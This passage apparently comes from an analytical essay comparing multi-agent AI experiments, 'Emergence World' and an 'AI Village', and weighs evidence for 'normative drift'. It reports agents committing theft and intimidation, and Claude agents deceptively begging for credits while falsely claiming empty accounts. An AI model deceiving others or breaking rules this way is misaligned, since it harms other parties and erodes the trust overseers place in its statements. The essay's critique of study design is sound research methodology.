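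This design avoids several of the Village's problems. The goal and the scaffold stayed the same, and all the agents began with empty memories. The researchers also ran each version "several times" and found broadly consistent outcomes, though they don't give the number of runs and describe only one per version in detail. The consistency is good evidence that the models behave differently in this town. But the sample is still small. The ten agents in a world rob and vote with one another, so each world counts as one independent observation, much as each instance does in the calculation above.

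The paper's most relevant claim is that agents in the mixed world underwent "normative drift", meaning they took on the norms of those around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions among other Groks but only 0.4% in the mixed world. Claude agents went from no violations to 0.04%. The company describes this on its page as peaceful agents adopting intimidation and theft, but it amounts to three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claudes. The change in Grok is much larger, but the all-Grok world collapsed quickly, so the comparison is partly between a few desperate days and a longer, calmer period.

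Dishonesty seems to have changed in the opposite direction. In the all-Claude world, the researchers confirmed 18 cases, the most of any world, in which an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none when its account showed otherwise. In the mixed world, they confirmed no deception by the two Claudes, although two agents would have produced three or four cases at the all-Claude rate. Checking the cases mattered because the AI model that first searched for deception often flagged agents for truthfully reporting crimes. A test of Village agents would benefit from similar tasks, in which a ledger shows whether a statement is true.

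Even the clearest of these differences shows that an agent's company affects its behavior, not that the change lasts. The researchers did not move a Claude or a Grok from the mixed world to a world with only its own model to see whether it kept its new habits. Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI reports that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, had committed 91% of the crimes, and Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal. Crime may therefore have levelled off because of which agents were left, without any change in the survivors.

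The researchers say they make no causal claims about the models. They used mostly small, cheap models, and 15 days is much shorter than the Village's run. Emergence World therefore improves on the Village mainly as a test of how agents' behaviour depends on their underlying models and on the other agents around them. It would become a test of drift if somebody loaded the agents' memories from the last day into new copies and restarted the town.

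### Behaviour nobody thought to test for

The best argument for continuing a single long run is that a controlled test measures only what its designers thought to include. Someone designing a test of values in 2025 is unlikely to have included a question about issuing certificates for certificates, or about writing several hundred thousand numbered fragments. These habits came to light in the Village because the agents had months to develop or display them. Binksmith writes that when agents depart from their goal, staff often leave them alone to see how far they will go.

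An episode that suggests a hypothesis can't also confirm it, because observers noticed the episode for being unusual. Confirmation has to come from new runs. For Opus 4.5, staff could load its memory files from April and July 2026, before and after the fragments began, into fresh copies and leave other copies blank. They could then give each copy a free week and measure how much numbered text it produced. If the blank copies numbered everything too, the habit would come from the model rather than its memory. If only the July copies did, staff could delete every mention of fragments and milestones from the July file and see whether the numbering stopped.
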